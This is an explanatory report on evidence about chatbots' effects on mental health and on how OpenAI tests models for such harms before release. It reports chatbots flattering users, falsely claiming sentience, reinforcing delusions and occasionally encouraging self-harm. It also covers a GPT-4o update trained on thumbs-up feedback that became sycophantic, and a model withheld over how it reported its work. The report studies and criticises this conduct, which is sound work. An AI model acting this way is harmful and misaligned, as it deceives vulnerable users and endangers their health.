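OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated what share of users show signs of three problems in a given week. The numbers of people below are based on the roughly 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had that month.

| What OpenAI looked for | Share of weekly users | People | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
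| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, counting implicit signs and suicidal thoughts too |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some users appear in more than one row, so the rows don't add up to three million different people.

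To make these estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like, asked outside clinicians to review them, and used a system to flag matching conversations. It warned that the figures might change substantially as its methods improved.

Even an accurate detector makes many mistakes when it looks for something rare. Suppose 700 out of a million users really show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that wrongly flags only one in 1,000 of the others will add about 1,000 false alarms, so most of the people it flags won't have these signs. It will also miss some people who are ill, especially if they hide their symptoms. OpenAI acknowledged this trade-off but didn't publish the detector's error rates with its estimates.

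The figures are also weekly. The number of people who show signs of psychosis or mania over a year could be 560,000 if the same people show them every week, or many times higher if they are mostly different people each week.

All three estimates measure distress or signs of it, not harm caused by ChatGPT. A user who was suicidal before using ChatGPT counts the same as one who became suicidal while using it. Attachment to ChatGPT is closer to an effect of the chatbot, but the estimate doesn't show whether attached users are worse off than they would have been without it.

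Some of these users would also die by suicide even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. The world's suicide rate is roughly 9 per 100,000 people a year, which would mean about 72,000 deaths a year among 800 million users. This figure is rough because ChatGPT's users differ from the world's population in age and country. But some people will still have confided in a chatbot shortly before their deaths even if it did not contribute to them.

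### How often chatbots respond badly

OpenAI estimated that an update had reduced unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%, but it didn't publish how common they had been in real use, so there could still be a few hundred a week or a few hundred thousand. An unsatisfactory reply also isn't necessarily harmful, since it may only have failed to follow part of OpenAI's guidance.

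The most detailed public evidence about bad replies comes from users whose conversations had already gone wrong. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm or whose families did. Many of the 19 came from a support group. The researchers used an AI model to label the messages and checked a sample of the labels by hand.

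More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or the users' interests. In 21% of messages, the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. When users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot often acknowledged their feelings, but in a few cases it encouraged self-harm.

These logs are good evidence that chatbots have fed real users' delusions over many thousands of messages. The example of a lonely user who thinks his neighbours are sending him coded messages is plausible. But the researchers selected people who had been harmed and excluded logs without evidence of delusions, so the percentages can't be applied to ordinary users. They also didn't analyse a comparison group of ordinary conversations, and the chatbots might be about as sycophantic with someone planning a holiday.

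Conversations tended to last much longer after either side expressed romantic interest. The affection may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have become affectionate. *DelusionEval* (2026) reports that newer chatbots still show some of the same behaviors when researchers test them on such conversations.

### What trials can rule out

A randomized trial is the best way to find out whether a chatbot worsens people's mental health, because it assigns people to treatments by chance. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voice styles, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever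 they liked.

By the end of the trial, participants were slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less with other people. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so something else, such as the holidays, may have caused both changes. People who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could discuss anything, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. A design change could therefore reduce one harm and increase another.

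People who used the chatbot for longer were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. The researchers didn't assign how long people talked, so loneliness may have led to longer use rather than the other way round. They adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which helps, but this doesn't account for someone who went through a breakup in the second week and then talked to ChatGPT every night. The trial also provides no evidence about the most extreme use, because even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day.

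In a larger British trial, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal workings of an openly available model to make it more or less "relationship-seeking" (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). The warmer versions joked, claimed feelings and took a personal interest in the user. For four weeks, 2,028 adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

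The warmer versions made people more attached. Participants reported more sadness when conversations ended and more intention to seek AI companionship in future, both by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. But the researchers found no discernible difference in emotional health. Their estimate was zero, with an interval from 0.05 standard deviations worse to 0.05 better, so warmth is unlikely to have had a large average effect over a month. However, the trial compared warm chatbots with cold ones and didn't randomly assign anyone to go without a chatbot.

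Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who increasingly wanted to talk to the chatbot while enjoying it less, a pattern that can precede dependence. They estimated that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would develop this pattern. If those people also discussed emotional topics, the estimate was one more for every 11. Many people who show this pattern may never develop a problem that a doctor would treat.

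In a smaller trial, 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or social health, and the word games were more habit-forming, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

None of these trials could detect a rare but severe harm. Even if nobody among the 2,028 people in the British trial had become psychotic, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1 in 700, which would be more than a million people if it applied to all of ChatGPT's users. The researchers also monitored participants' welfare throughout, a protection that people using a chatbot on their own don't have.

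### Do chatbots make people distressed, or do distressed people use chatbots?

Surveys can include many more people and follow them for longer, but they can't easily separate cause from effect. For *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,847 people in spring 2025. After adjusting for age, income and other characteristics, they found that people who used AI every day had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. On a 27-point scale of symptoms, daily users averaged 7.4 and everyone else 6.3. The researchers point out that their results fit depression leading to AI use just as well as the reverse.

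People in distress do turn to chatbots. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* reports that about 35% of 1,805 American adults under 50 used AI at least weekly for mental-health support, and 5.5% regularly spent hours discussing their concerns with it. Some evidence suggests that distress comes before dependence on AI. In a study of Chinese adolescents described in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence, but dependence didn't predict worse mental health.

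The small correlations in this literature are also fragile. Among Chinese university students, *Beyond Frequency* found no link between depressive symptoms and how often students used AI overall. Students who used it for companionship had slightly more symptoms, but the link was a little stronger for programming or writing. Debugging code with a chatbot seems unlikely to be worse for someone than confiding in one, so these differences may mostly reflect which students choose each use.

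Studies that follow the same people over time help show whether chatbots cause harm. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Users who were heavily engaged at the start tended to stay that way, and those still heavily engaged a year later had lower well-being. Spending less time with other people in person accounted for most of the link.

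This fits the worry that chatbots displace friends, but the effect was tiny. For users who were one standard deviation more engaged at the start, spending less time with other people accounted for well-being only 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower. The researchers measured later engagement, time with other people and later well-being in the same survey, so they can't tell which changed first. Some users may have become unhappy, then stopped seeing friends and talked to the chatbot instead. Nearly two-thirds of the original group didn't answer the second survey, and if the most distressed users dropped out, the true effect could be larger.

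A chatbot can cause harm even when the user's distress provably came first, because it can make a mild delusion much stronger. Judging that harm requires estimating how the user would have fared without the chatbot, the same comparison that makes uplift hard to measure. He might have called his sister, who would have told him to see a doctor. He might also have spent the night on a forum full of people who shared his belief, or talked to nobody.

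### What doctors have recorded

Psychiatric records contain severe cases that trials are too small to find. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 people who received mental-health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients, or 0.013%, whose chatbot use seemed to have worsened their psychosis.

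Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode. The researchers judged that the chatbot amplified existing or emerging symptoms in 18 patients and brought on new symptoms in only three previously healthy ones. If they are right, most of the people at greatest risk are already becoming ill, perhaps without knowing it. Asking users whether they have a diagnosis would miss many of them.

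The 0.013% could be much too low. Patients were counted only if they or a clinician brought up chatbots and someone wrote it down, and people who never sought care weren't included. Bergson and colleagues say their figure "converges" with OpenAI's 0.07%, but the two aren't really comparable. Theirs is the share of one hospital's mental-health patients over more than three years whose notes linked a chatbot to worse psychosis. OpenAI's is the share of all ChatGPT users who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a single week, whatever the cause.

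The doctors recorded 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a notably flattering model, in May 2024. The timing suggests GPT-4o may have contributed, but over the same period many more people started using chatbots, and news reports gave doctors a reason to ask about them. The researchers say their study design can't establish cause.

Moore and colleagues report that Danish researchers found a similar number of cases, 38 patients whose notes indicated that a chatbot may have played a harmful role. Individual case reports give more detail but have the same problem. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice. As the title indicates, his doctors attributed the episode to substance use. The chatbot may have made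 the episode longer or more dangerous without starting it.

"AI psychosis" is not an established diagnosis, and *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots, concludes that the evidence so far cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. That conclusion is right by the standard of scientific proof, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to act on weaker evidence, as OpenAI did when it couldn't rule out that ChatGPT agent would help a novice make a weapon.

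### Evidence that chatbots help

Some chatbots improve people's mental health. Heinz and colleagues tested a therapy chatbot in a trial with 210 patients, as *The Digital Mirror* recounts. After a month, symptoms had fallen significantly more among patients who used it than among those on a waiting list. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a review of earlier reviews, reports average improvements of about 0.26 standard deviations for depression and 0.19 for anxiety.

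Those benefits are several times larger than the average harms in the studies of ordinary chatbots. However, most of this evidence concerns products designed to treat people, usually over a short period, so it doesn't show that a general-purpose chatbot helps someone who confides in it every night for a year. In the British trial, people who discussed emotional topics with a general-purpose model had slightly worse emotional health after a month than people who discussed politics.

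General-purpose chatbots may still prevent some deaths. Mint's *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model* reports that Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer, says GPT-4o talked him out of a suicide attempt and later encouraged him to repair his relationship with his parents. Nobody can know what he would have done otherwise, but accounts of harm have the same weakness, so it would be inconsistent to accept one kind and dismiss the other. Prevented suicides are also harder to count than suicides, because they don't lead to coroners' reports or lawsuits.

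### What families allege, and how the companies answer

In August 2025, a California couple, Matthew and Maria Raine, filed a wrongful-death suit, *Raine v. OpenAI*, over their 16-year-old son, Adam. He first used ChatGPT for homework and later began confiding in it. According to court records, when he compared the chatbot with his brother, it replied, "And I'm still here. Still listening. Still your friend." PolitiFact's *Chatbots’ ‘friend’-like qualities draw scrutiny* reports that his parents allege it acted as a "suicide coach".

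OpenAI called Adam's death a tragedy but denied responsibility. It argued that he had shown risk factors for suicide long before he used ChatGPT, and that he broke its terms, which prohibit using the chatbot for self-harm. Earlier risk factors are directly relevant to what caused his death, though a bad reply may do the most harm to someone already at risk. The argument about the terms concerns legal responsibility, since a rule against using a product for self-harm doesn't change whether the product made self-harm more likely.

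The chat transcripts are evidence of what ChatGPT wrote. No court seems to have ruled on the allegation that its replies caused Adam's death.

By early 2026, a California court had coordinated several suits against OpenAI into one proceeding in San Francisco. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) puts the number at 12, while Mint counted 13. Five of the eight cases in the original request for coordination concerned the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Four of those five alleged that OpenAI had violated a California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgement in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), saying that initial filings often leave out important circumstances. It also said that the families' lawyers planned to file more cases.

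On October 10, 2026, The Wall Street Journal linked long ChatGPT conversations during the previous year to at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting. It associated GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired, with several of the cases and counted at least 13 lawsuits over the model. It also said that other AI models were implicated in some cases. Digital Trends, summarising the report, cautioned that these associations don't establish that chatbots caused the incidents.

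Days later, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Many of their claims resemble ones that Meta had recently settled, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Around the start of December, the families in San Francisco were still waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible, KQED reported in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

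The court may have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI's filings call it a "software based service", and product-liability law traditionally doesn't cover services, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If the court agreed that ChatGPT is a service, the families could lose some of their claims regardless of whether it hurt anyone. Some judges have also required physical injury. A New York case against a gambling company failed partly for that reason, which suggests that users who became dependent on a chatbot could find it harder to sue than families of users who died.

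The lawsuits against Character.AI ended without establishing whether its chatbots caused harm. Megan Garcia sued the company in 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had used one of its chatbots. The company denied her allegations and argued that the US Constitution protected its chatbots' output as free speech. In May 2025 a federal judge let her main claims proceed. Lawyers disagree about whether the ruling treated the chatbot as a product. National Law Review says it did, whereas Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question remained open. The company settled with Garcia and several other families in early 2026. The settlements aren't findings of fault, since a company may settle because it expects to lose or because it wants to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial.

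The same caution applies to early victories in court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit by the estate of a man who had killed his mother and himself. The judge decided only that the case differed enough from another suit over the same events to continue alongside it.

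A verdict against OpenAI would concern harm to one person, so it couldn't establish whether ChatGPT harms ten people a year or 10,000.

### How large could the effect be?

Chatbots probably have a small average effect on most users' mental health over a few weeks or months. The trials found little or no change, and surveys show only weak associations between chatbot use and poor mental health, even before accounting for distressed people being drawn to chatbots. Chatbots can foster attachment in a minority of users. A much smaller group has become seriously ill or died after conversations in which a chatbot appears to have made things worse. Dozens of these cases have been documented, but nobody has searched for them systematically across all users.

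A harm too small for any of these studies to detect could still be very large in total. If ChatGPT raised its users' suicide rate by 3%, about 2,000 more people would die each year, which might be enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A 3% decrease would save about as many. No public evidence can show whether ChatGPT raises the rate by that much, lowers it by that much, or has no effect.

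A trial couldn't do so either. By a standard calculation, researchers would need to follow about 190 million people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3% rise in suicides. They could instead study a more common outcome, such as the signs of suicidal planning that OpenAI finds in 0.15% of weekly users, but detecting a 3% change in that would still take about 12 million people per group. No university could recruit that many, but OpenAI has enough users to run such a trial by giving some of them an update before others.

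The comparison could mislead, because a kinder chatbot might prompt more people to admit that they are suicidal, raising the count even if the chatbot was helping them. OpenAI could check for this by also asking users how they were doing. It did something similar for *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), which used automated classifiers on more than three million conversations without anyone reading them, and linked 4,076 survey replies to the respondents' accounts. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, so researchers could learn most by following that group closely.

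Simpler disclosures would also help. OpenAI could publish its detector's error rates, how often ChatGPT actually gives bad replies, and how many of the users it flags each week are new. It could also report whether signs of psychosis usually appear before or after someone starts talking to ChatGPT for hours a day. If the signs nearly always came first, it would be much less plausible that chatbots often make healthy people psychotic, though the order alone wouldn't prove cause.

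The most sensitive data are the conversations of people who have died. Laura Reiley, a journalist whose daughter Sophie discussed suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT before her death in February 2025, has urged OpenAI to give researchers access to such conversations. Sam Altman has refused to release them without the users' consent, according to Complex's *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role*. His concern about privacy is reasonable, since people tell chatbots things they have told nobody else. But researchers could study the chats without making them public. OpenAI could ask living users whether researchers may study their conversations after they die, and independent researchers could examine the chats with names removed, as Moore and colleagues did with some of theirs.

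Researchers would also need the conversations of similar users who survived. If ChatGPT gave both groups the same kinds of replies, the replies would be less likely to explain the deaths. If it more often discouraged the survivors from acting and encouraged them to call someone, that would be some of the strongest evidence yet that its replies affect whether users survive.

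## How is a chatbot tested for mental-health harm, and can a bad result stop a launch?

A developer can test how a chatbot replies to distressed people without knowing how often its replies cause harm. OpenAI now includes such tests in its standard safety testing and reports the results when it releases a model. But it doesn't seem to have published a score that a model must reach, and in August 2026 it released a model that had scored worse than its predecessor on self-harm.

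### An update that users liked

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy in April 2025, when it released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The problem came from training. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals rate the model's answers, for example on correctness or safety. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The new signal and several other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

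Before the launch, the update did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, though they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly checked whether the model might help malicious users. OpenAI also checked answers to questions about suicide and health, but its research on emotional reliance hadn't yet become part of the launch process.

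OpenAI had to weigh a few experts' unease against good test results. It launched the update because users liked it, and later described this as "the wrong call". The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy because it measured users' approval of a model that OpenAI had just trained to win their approval, so a more sycophantic model might well do better.

The update reached all users by Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

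OpenAI then promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence of a problem was indirect measurements or testers' impressions and user trials went well. Under that rule, the testers' unease could have stopped the April update. But OpenAI didn't say how much unease would be enough, so decision-makers could still overrule the testers.

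### How OpenAI scores a reply

In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models. It already tested for suicide and self-harm.

Each test gives the model a set of difficult conversations to reply to, and another AI model checks whether each reply breaks OpenAI's policy. The score, which OpenAI calls "not_unsafe", is the share of replies that don't break it. If the lonely user mentioned his neighbours' coded messages, a reply should pass if it took his fear seriously without confirming the belief, and fail if it agreed with him.

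OpenAI used this measure to compare ChatGPT's default model from August 2025 with the version it released on October 3:

| Test | August model | October model |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health (delusions, psychosis or mania) | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm, intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |

OpenAI released the August model before the mental-health and emotional-reliance tests existed, so it didn't know the model would fail nearly three-quarters of the mental-health test.

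OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the result doesn't mean that ChatGPT gave bad replies to three-quarters of deluded users. This choice of cases probably also exaggerates the improvement. If a teacher wrote an exam using only questions that a student had got wrong before, the student's score would probably rise even if he had learned little. Failures on the mental-health test fell by about 90%, but OpenAI estimated that they fell by only 65% in difficult conversations with real users. Clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable replies, though they compared the new model with GPT-4o, not the August model.

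OpenAI writes the policy and uses the same detailed guides to train the model and track its performance, so a high score mainly shows that the model has learned OpenAI's idea of a good reply. More than 170 clinicians helped with this work, but when OpenAI asked clinicians to judge whether replies were desirable, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. A model could satisfy the policy in 93% of cases and still give many replies that a particular psychiatrist would reject.

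Even a reply that every psychiatrist approved of might not help the lonely user, who could decide that the chatbot was part of the plot and stay up all night. The test ends with the reply, so it can't measure whether he sleeps, calls his sister or sees a doctor.

### Why long conversations need separate tests

A chatbot that handles the lonely user's first message well may do worse by the eightieth. It responds to its own earlier replies as well as to the user, so agreeing that one message was strange may make it more likely to agree about the next. OpenAI has also seen ChatGPT's memory of a user make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence that this is widespread.

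OpenAI's older tests of longer exchanges scripted both sides of the conversation up to the chatbot's final reply, and the grader checked only that reply. The model therefore couldn't change the course of the conversation for better or worse. In the newer tests, a simulated user responds to what the chatbot says, and the grader checks every chatbot reply, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), a report on tests of new ChatGPT models.

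In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. A year later, according to Digital Trends, it reported that its newer models followed its policies in roughly 99% of replies during long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. If those figures are right, violations fell from about one reply in seven to about one in 100.

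Simulated users don't behave exactly like real ones. They may describe their delusions more clearly than someone who is ill, or give them up more easily. Testers can reduce this problem by comparing simulated conversations with real ones, but they usually need a developer's help.

### What outside testers found in 2026

Transluce, a nonprofit lab that OpenAI later chose as one of its embedded assessors, got that help. On August 31, 2026, it published what it calls the most extensive independent test of how AI models respond to people in a mental-health crisis. The lab had 157 simulated users hold more than 50,000 conversations with 77 versions of models from eight developers. Automated judges checked the conversations for 14 behaviors, which Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

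The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for the older GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5. The lonely user would therefore be much safer with a new model, but his risk would still depend heavily on which one he used.

Transluce found almost no cases of the newer models endorsing or facilitating suicide. In the few cases where they helped someone prepare for death, they tended to treat the request as a practical task, such as writing a farewell note to the family. They also helped with stories about suicide even when details suggested that the user was writing about himself. Transluce calls this a gray area, and a rule against all stories about suicide would also hinder novelists.

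OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to study their consumer apps. OpenAI and Anthropic also gave it anonymized information about how people discuss mental health with their chatbots. The access and information made the test more realistic, but a lab that depends on developers for access has a reason to stay on good terms with them. Transluce published its conversations, its judges' results and a template of its legal agreements with the companies, so other researchers can look for signs of bias.

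Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London also found a large improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, according to Digital Trends.

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, reached a much harsher verdict. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT with extra protections for teenagers. Common Sense Media's testers ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch, and its report, *ChatGPT for Teens*, rates the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18.

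The group's clinical reviewers thought much of what ChatGPT told teenagers in crisis was sound. It refused to give a minimum calorie count to a tester posing as a 13-year-old with an eating disorder, and repeatedly told her to talk to her mother and see a pediatrician. But it was less reliable at telling teenagers where to get help. Using accounts registered to 13-year-olds, the testers sent it 201 prompts that psychiatrists had decided in advance warranted a crisis resource.

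| What ChatGPT's reply included | Before the teen version | After |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A hotline, a specific professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

For depression, the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3%. Before the launch, almost every ChatGPT reply to these prompts also asked at least one question, often to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger, but only 13% did afterwards.

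The alerts for parents did worse. Testers linked more than a dozen new teen accounts to parent accounts, then held explicit conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. No alerts reached the parent accounts. OpenAI told Common Sense Media that alerts start working only about three hours after accounts are linked. The group replied that some of its accounts had been linked for longer than that, and it stood by its interpretation.

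The group can't be sure that the teen version caused the changes in ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI introduced new models in ChatGPT on August 6, partway through the earlier round of testing, and that may explain some of the difference. The group also didn't measure how often its reviewers agreed with one another.

Still, its results resemble those of an earlier study by Common Sense Media (2025), which found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide but still often failed to recognise other conditions. In 2026, ChatGPT offered some kind of help in 88% of replies to the suicide and self-harm prompts that warranted it, a higher rate than for the 201 prompts overall.

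### Why the results can differ

OpenAI can accurately report 99% compliance while Common Sense Media accurately reports that ChatGPT's results were unacceptable by its standards, because the two judge replies by different criteria. Suppose a depressed 15-year-old says that nothing matters any more, and ChatGPT urges her to talk to her father tonight. OpenAI's grader might well pass that reply because it contains nothing dangerous. Common Sense Media would count it as a success for involving an adult, but also as a missed referral if its psychiatrists had decided the message warranted one.

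Results also depend heavily on whether a test counts replies or conversations. OpenAI reports the share of replies that comply, while Transluce reports the share of conversations in which the model reinforced a delusion. Transluce's conversations averaged about 20 messages, so perhaps ten came from the chatbot. If each of those ten replies had an independent 1% chance of being bad, nearly 10% of conversations would contain at least one bad reply. Bad replies probably cluster, though, because a chatbot that has accepted a delusion is likely to keep accepting it. At the same 1% rate, fewer conversations would then contain a bad reply, but those that did would contain more of them.

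Some tests cover a model and others a finished product. OpenAI runs many of its safety tests without ChatGPT's extra protections, to check the model's underlying behavior. Those tests can't detect failures in the protections themselves, such as a parental alert that doesn't arrive. The protections also may not make up for a weak model. Transluce found that the consumer apps showed banners pointing to crisis services but weren't otherwise generally safer than the versions developers use.

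The two organizations may also have tested different models with the same name. Transluce tested models released up to July 2026, but Common Sense Media began its second round after OpenAI introduced an August version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Finally, an average score can hide failures in the most serious cases. OpenAI's launch reports include scores on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) identified 332 of them as being about mental health. Based on the paper's percentages, about 89 of those concerned postpartum depression, 15 a suicidal crisis and only three psychosis. A model could get all three psychosis conversations wrong with almost no effect on its overall score.

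OpenAI published a broader test on September 23, 2026. It developed the test with more than 80 licensed experts because most earlier ones focused on emergencies, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). Just over half of the test's 1,215 invented conversations involve less acute problems. For each conversation, two specialists independently wrote criteria for a good reply, and a third reviewed them. Each criterion is worth between minus 10 and 10 points, so a reply can lose points for a harmful remark. *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*, from the technology site Diario TI, reports that models still had trouble asking for the right context and judging urgency. That fits Common Sense Media's finding about the missing questions.

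Clinicians wrote the criteria, but GPT-5.6 Sol graded each reply against them. Diario TI cautions that the scores aren't an independent clinical validation, because OpenAI designed the test, chose the grader and published the results. However, OpenAI made the test open, so other researchers can repeat it with a different grader.

### Scores without a pass mark

The August 2026 update is the best public example of what OpenAI does with a bad mental-health result. In simulated long conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as the model it was replacing on mental health and emotional reliance, but worse on self-harm by a statistically significant margin. OpenAI released it anyway because tests with real users had shown no increase in undesirable replies on any of the three subjects. The company said it would keep monitoring the model and investigate why the simulated and real-user results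 differed.

This decision resembles the one OpenAI regretted in April 2025, when it let a good trial with users outweigh a warning from another source. But the 2026 evidence was much better, because OpenAI looked for bad replies instead of measuring whether users liked the model. A statistically significant decline can also be small, and a simulated user designed to provoke failures may expose a weakness that real users seldom encounter.

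The trial is still only limited reassurance. OpenAI didn't say how many people took part, so the trial may have been too small to detect a rise in rare but dangerous replies. OpenAI could have investigated before the release instead of after it, but it deserves credit for publishing a result that made its own model look worse.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released the following month, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three subjects. But Sol had done worse on self-harm than the model before it, so Astra could still have done worse on self-harm than that earlier model. As with uplift, comparing each model only with the previous one can hide a longer trend.

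OpenAI says it tests Astra's underlying behavior to make sure it "meets our safety bar", but doesn't give a number for that bar. It is more specific about biology. For GPT-6 Sol, a later model, OpenAI published four biology scores next to the levels that would suggest High capability. On one test of virology troubleshooting, the level was 31% and the model scored 50.6%. GPT-6 Sol exceeded two of the four levels, and OpenAI treated it as High. These levels don't block a release by themselves, but outsiders can use them to see which biology results counted as a warning. They can't tell this from OpenAI's mental-health scores.

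OpenAI doesn't appear to have held back any model because of a mental-health score. In 2025 it promised to treat problems including poor reliability and deception as possible grounds for blocking a launch, and it has come closer to keeping that promise on behavior other than mental health. It withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly over how the model reported its work to users, which falls under reliability and perhaps deception. It also requires its most capable models to pass tests of whether they act as intended before most of its staff can use them.

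Setting a pass mark is difficult partly because OpenAI keeps making its mental-health tests harder. Once every model scores 99% on a test, it reveals few faults, so OpenAI writes new tests around its models' current failures. A score of 90% on this year's test might therefore reflect better behavior than 99% on last year's, and OpenAI warns against comparing scores from different launch reports.

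A fixed threshold can still work for behavior that doesn't change much, such as giving a suicidal teenager a way to reach help. Common Sense Media sets a threshold of 95% for the most severe harms it tests, and ChatGPT for Teens fell below it on three of the five. The group could only ask OpenAI to pause marketing the product, which had already launched.

For tests that keep changing, OpenAI could run the old and new models on the same version of the test and refuse to release the new model if it did worse by more than a stated margin. OpenAI already makes this comparison. If the rule had allowed no statistically significant decline, the August update would have failed on self-harm, and OpenAI would have had to fix the model or openly make an exception.

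## Which harms can be left to monitoring after release?

A developer can reasonably leave a harm to monitoring if it will notice the harm early and can correct it before many people are hurt. Fewer harms meet that condition than one might expect. OpenAI relied on monitoring in August 2026, when it released an update that had scored worse on self-harm. But the company had taken nearly ten months to retire GPT-4o after the model's flattery first caused alarm. It had also flagged a mass shooter's account eight months before she killed anyone, but didn't tell the police. And once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't take the model back.

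### The case for waiting

Each extra test before release delays a product that helps people, and testers can't foresee everything that hundreds of millions of users will do. If a harm builds up from many small cases, the developer can learn from the early ones and change the model. That may not be possible with a pandemic, because the first attack may do all the damage. On this argument, the decision to release should depend mainly on sudden or irreversible harms, and gradual ones should be left to monitoring. OpenAI's test of whether a harm is "instantaneous or irremediable" follows much the same reasoning, as does its preference for monitoring political manipulation.

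The harm done before a flaw is fixed is the rate of harm multiplied by the time it takes to notice and fix the flaw. For example, a flaw might lead to the death of one in seven million users a year, or 100 people a year among 700 million. If the company needs six months to notice the flaw and nine to fix it, about 125 people die in that time. If it needs eight days in all, about two do. So a gradual harm can be left to monitoring only if the company can notice and fix it quickly.

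The company would have to find this flaw in the conversations themselves. Counting deaths wouldn't reveal it, because the yearly number of suicides in a group that size varies by more than 100 through chance alone.

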